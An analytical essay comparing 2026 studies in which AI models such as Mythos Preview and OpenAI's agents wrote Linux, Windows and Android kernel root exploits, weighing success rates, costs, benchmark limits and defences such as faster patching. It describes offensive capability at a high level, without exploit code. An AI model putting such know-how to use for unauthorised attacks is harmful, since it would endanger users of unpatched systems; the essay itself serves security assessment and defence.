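In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory-corruption flaws in the Linux kernel, filed in 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable. The researchers then asked it to write a root exploit for each, using other flaws as well where one wasn't enough. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first prompt.

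Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number, but more than half of 40 means at least 21. The success rate depends heavily on the denominator (arithmetic):

| Flaws counted | Success rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 that the model chose | at least 52.5% | how often an attempt works once the model thinks a flaw is promising |
| All 100 on the list | at least 21% | how much of the list the model turned into root exploits |

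An attacker who can choose any flaw cares about the rate for the 40 flaws the model chose. The rate for all 100 is more relevant to how dangerous a typical flaw on the list is, although it counts the 60 flaws the model never tried as failures. Choosing targets cautiously also raises the rate for chosen flaws without producing more exploits. If the model had picked only 25 flaws and exploited 21 of them, that rate would have been 84%.

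Even among the 21, a flaw may not lead to root by itself. In one of the two exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail, the original flaw only lets the attacker read kernel memory, and a second flaw gives the control needed for root. That exploit took under a day and cost less than $2,000, and the other took half a day and cost less than $1,000. The researchers chose these two to show the model's abilities, so the exploits may be harder than average. Carlini and colleagues don't report the cost of the failed attempts.

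Mythos Preview did much worse on ExploitGym, where it solved 12 of 193 kernel cases (6%). Some of those cases are impossible to solve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites an estimate from ExploitGym's developers that 60% to 70% of all its cases allow a full exploit. If 65% of the kernel cases do, Mythos Preview solved about 10% of the possible ones, which is still less than half of 21%. ExploitGym's two-hour limit probably explains part of the remaining gap, since even the quicker of the two published exploits took half a day.

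Anthropic's test also has some limits of its own:

- Both published exploits need NET_ADMIN, the right to change network settings, which most hardened machines deny to ordinary users. Carlini and colleagues say that they have exploits of similar complexity that need no special rights, but they don't say how many of the successes in this test needed them.
- In a few cases the model referred to published walkthroughs of the same flaw. The researchers doubt that memory explains the results, because Mythos Preview also wrote nearly a dozen kernel exploits that chain two to four flaws, most of them unpatched or only recently patched. This is good evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how many of the older flaws the model would have exploited without the walkthroughs.
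- The starting information is unclear. Carlini and colleagues write that the model began with a flaw's public identifier and a commit identifier, but they also describe one exploit as starting from a fuzzer's report, which can contain much more about the crash.

### Anthropic's study of Firefox and Windows patches

Anthropic's June 2026 study is closer in design to K-Repro. Xiao and colleagues gave agents the public fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the Windows kernel, and counted crashes and exploits separately. Six models had three trials at each Firefox flaw, and the Windows test also used three trials per flaw. One success in three was enough, so these are best-of-three results:

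| Model | Firefox crashes | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 15 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The two models were fairly close at causing crashes but far apart at writing exploits, so a benchmark that measured only crashes would have made them look similar. On Windows, Opus 4.8 gained the ability to read and write kernel memory in several trials and found a way around address randomisation, but it never combined these to take control of the machine.

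Exploits also cost much more than crashes. Mythos Preview's 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total and its eight exploits cost $15,700, which works out to about $120 per crash and almost $2,000 per exploit.

Xiao and colleagues also gave three models 50 trials at triggering each Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 flaws (39%) in every trial, half its best-of-three count. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each triggered one flaw in every trial.

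The Windows results are more useful for thinking about Linux. They also concern a kernel, the exploit starts from an ordinary account, and the flaws became public after every tested model's knowledge cutoff, so the agents couldn't have memorised them. Linux should be easier in one respect, because its source code is public, while the Windows agents had to work from compiled programs and automatically reconstructed code.

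But the rate of 8 in 21 can't be applied to Linux. The Windows and Linux kernels arrange and protect memory differently, and Microsoft had already labelled all 21 flaws as privilege escalation bugs, whereas Linux commit messages often don't mention the security risk. The Firefox results are even less applicable to the Linux kernel, because the agents attacked only the JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox.

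### OpenAI's search for new flaws

In October 2026, OpenAI ran a much larger campaign against the latest Linux kernel and described it the next month in a post called *A thousand fewer paths to root*. According to Help Net Security, one group of agents first picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the kernel. Other agents searched that code for flaws, tried to trigger them, and wrote exploits for the most promising ones. The exploits had to work on a standard desktop system with its normal protections on.

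| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by the agents | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

OpenAI's agents reproduced 74.7% of the possible flaws, but this rate is not comparable to K-Repro's 56%. K-Repro's agent received 100 patches that someone else had chosen, and each flaw it failed to understand lowered its score. OpenAI's agents had no patches and proposed the flaws themselves, so the flaws they overlooked did not affect their score. An agent that reported only ten flaws and triggered nine would score 90%, even if it had missed a thousand others. The 74.7% therefore measures how often the agents were right when they reported a flaw. Nobody knows how many flaws the kernel contains, so the share that they found is unknown.

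The success rate for going from a triggered flaw to a root exploit also looks high, at 1,169 of 1,724 (68%), but it has a similar problem because the agents concentrated on promising bugs. The published accounts don't give how many bugs the agents tried to exploit or how many times they tried each one. The 1,169 exploits also include duplicates and trace back to 948 flaws.

The whole run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per distinct flaw. OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, which has stronger defences and exposes less code to attackers. There it produced 21 root exploits for $32,936, which works out to about $1,570 each, only about a fifth more than the cost per flaw in the whole run. However, a short search may find the easiest flaws first, so the cost per exploit could rise as those run out.

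Other people knew about many of the flaws by the time OpenAI finished its analysis ten days later. Maintainers had fixed 61 in the mainline and prepared patches for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 43% of the 948. Help Net Security presents the numbers as a sign of the maintainers' speed. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* takes them to mean that not all of the findings were new. Both could be true, since OpenAI itself had sent out hundreds of reports.

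### Whether Linux flaws carry over to Android

Android leaves out many of the kernel's features and restricts what apps can do, so a known Linux flaw may be harmless on a phone. Shehada and Qian followed almost three years of published Linux flaws to see how many still mattered:

| Check | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| Published between January 2024 and September 2026 | 10,301 |
| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 |
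| Could corrupt memory or leak data | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a particular Android release | 152 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Turned into a root exploit | 17 |

The agent could trigger very few of the flaws from an Android app. Of the 114 it couldn't trigger, over 60% required permissions that ordinary apps don't have, and about 20% needed kernel features that Android had switched off. Most of these failures therefore happened because an ordinary app can't reach the flaw, not because the agent lacked skill.

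Shehada and Qian found that the 17 that did carry over were still enough to give an attacker a working exploit for the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 throughout the period they studied, from each phone's launch to October 2026. The true number is probably higher, since 16 of the 21 failed exploit attempts ended because they reached the limit of $1,250 per flaw. In two of those, the agent had already gained root on its own test machine.

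Carlini and colleagues warn that just recompiling the kernel with different settings would probably break their exploits. Shehada and Qian's results suggest that this fragility protects users very little. They asked the agent to adapt each of the 17 exploits to a newer version of the same kernel branch and to a neighbouring branch, and all 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was $12 for the same branch and $33 for the neighbouring one, though a few attempts cost several hundred dollars.

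### How far to trust the results

The reported costs of a root exploit are surprisingly similar across the four studies:

| Study | Cost per root exploit | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, Linux | under $1,000 and under $2,000 | two selected exploits |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | about $2,000 | $15,700 spread over eight exploits |
| OpenAI, Linux | about $1,280 | the whole campaign, including the search for flaws |
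| Shehada and Qian, Android | $1,692 | screening and all failed attempts |

Shehada and Qian's figure depends heavily on what is counted. Their median successful exploit cost $321, about a fifth of the full price. None of the figures includes the salaries of the experts who built the systems and checked the results, so an amateur with $2,000 should not expect the same outcome.

The campaigns have strengths as evidence. OpenAI's targets were up to date and had their normal defences on, and 948 flaws are far too many to be explained by luck. The new flaws can't have been in the training data as known vulnerabilities. As maintainers publish the fixes, outsiders will be able to confirm that the bugs exist. Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some secret reports and exploits, so that it can later prove it had those files in April. But a fingerprint can't prove that an exploit works,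 and Anthropic's claim about the 40 older flaws isn't backed by fingerprints.

Both companies also benefit from impressive results. TechRadar writes that OpenAI's report "reads like guerilla marketing" for an unnamed model. The report compares this model with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which developed 24 root exploits, but readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model without knowing whether both had the same budget and tools. When the companies published their results, outsiders couldn't repeat the tests because OpenAI had not released its model and Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

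Epoch AI, an outside organization, assessed Anthropic's Mythos Preview using public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit writing, and several of the scores came from the developers. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

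The Android study is probably the best support for the companies' main claim. Shehada and Qian don't work for an AI developer, they used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and they report their failures in detail. They gave the agent no advice on how to write exploits. Ten of the 38 triggered flaws already had a public exploit, and the agent succeeded on seven of those and ten of the other 28. It couldn't look up the published exploits online, though it may have seen some in training.

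### What an attacker still has to do

A local root exploit is useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine. An attacker might gain that access through a stolen password, a malicious app or a flaw in a website. Breaking in over a network through a kernel flaw is much harder. Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans.

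Xiao and colleagues list other work that a benchmark leaves out. The attacker has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Once the attacker has root, stealing data or spreading to other machines takes further effort.

Xiao and colleagues argue that writing the exploit was nevertheless the main obstacle for attackers, because so few people could do it. They cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. Prize money also supports their argument. Hacking competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a Linux root exploit, many times the $1,280 that OpenAI spent, although the prizes also cover finding the flaw.

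Their historical examples are weaker. One is the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Its creators used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, so the delay doesn't show how long it takes to write one from a patch. WannaCry also spread over networks without needing an account on each machine, whereas an attacker using a local kernel flaw first needs access to the machine, and getting it may be the harder part.

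Cheaper root exploits therefore most help attackers who already have limited access, such as a customer on a shared server or the maker of a malicious app. They help someone with no access much less. OpenAI's researchers advise treating an ordinary account on an unpatched system as equivalent to root access for a well-resourced attacker.

### What defenders can do with the same tools

An agent can identify urgent fixes that official warnings omit. Only three of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian exploited appeared in Android's security bulletins, so a phone maker that relied on the bulletins would have missed the other 14. The researchers spent $1,164 screening all 10,301 flaws and another $1,129 trying to trigger 152 of them. For about $2,300, a phone maker could have had a list of 38 flaws that an ordinary app can trigger, without writing any exploits. A developer who copies a fix to an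 older kernel can also run the programs that trigger these flaws to check whether the fix still works.

It's sometimes worth going on to write an exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that looked harmless because a standard defence should have blocked it. Mythos Preview's exploit showed that the defence didn't cover that part of the code. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed the kernel through 13 of them. A crash doesn't prove the ratings wrong, but the model also gained full control through one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

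Agents can also write the fixes. OpenAI's system produced a patch for each flaw it found, and Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* quotes the company as saying that automated patching is essential "to limit the exploitation window". But each fix that OpenAI gets into the mainline also starts a new patch gap, and hundreds arriving together will put more pressure on the distributions that have to test and ship them.

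People still have to check the results. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a page about its programme for helping open-source projects, warns that models produce many false positives, which add to maintainers' existing backlog, so engineers from the security company Trail of Bits review every finding by hand before it reaches a maintainer. Anthropic has a similar bottleneck. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

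The most direct defence is to install updates sooner. Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates and fixes that don't require a restart. Mozilla has already moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before users received them, and Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, so weekly releases shorten the delay but still leave attackers time to write an exploit.

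Systems that can't update quickly need other protection. OpenAI's researchers recommend sandboxes and isolation tools such as gVisor and Firecracker, which put another barrier between a program and the main kernel. Carlini and colleagues expect defences to lose much of their value if they only make an exploit tedious to write, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect barriers such as address randomisation will hold up better, because an attacker can't get past them without a further flaw.
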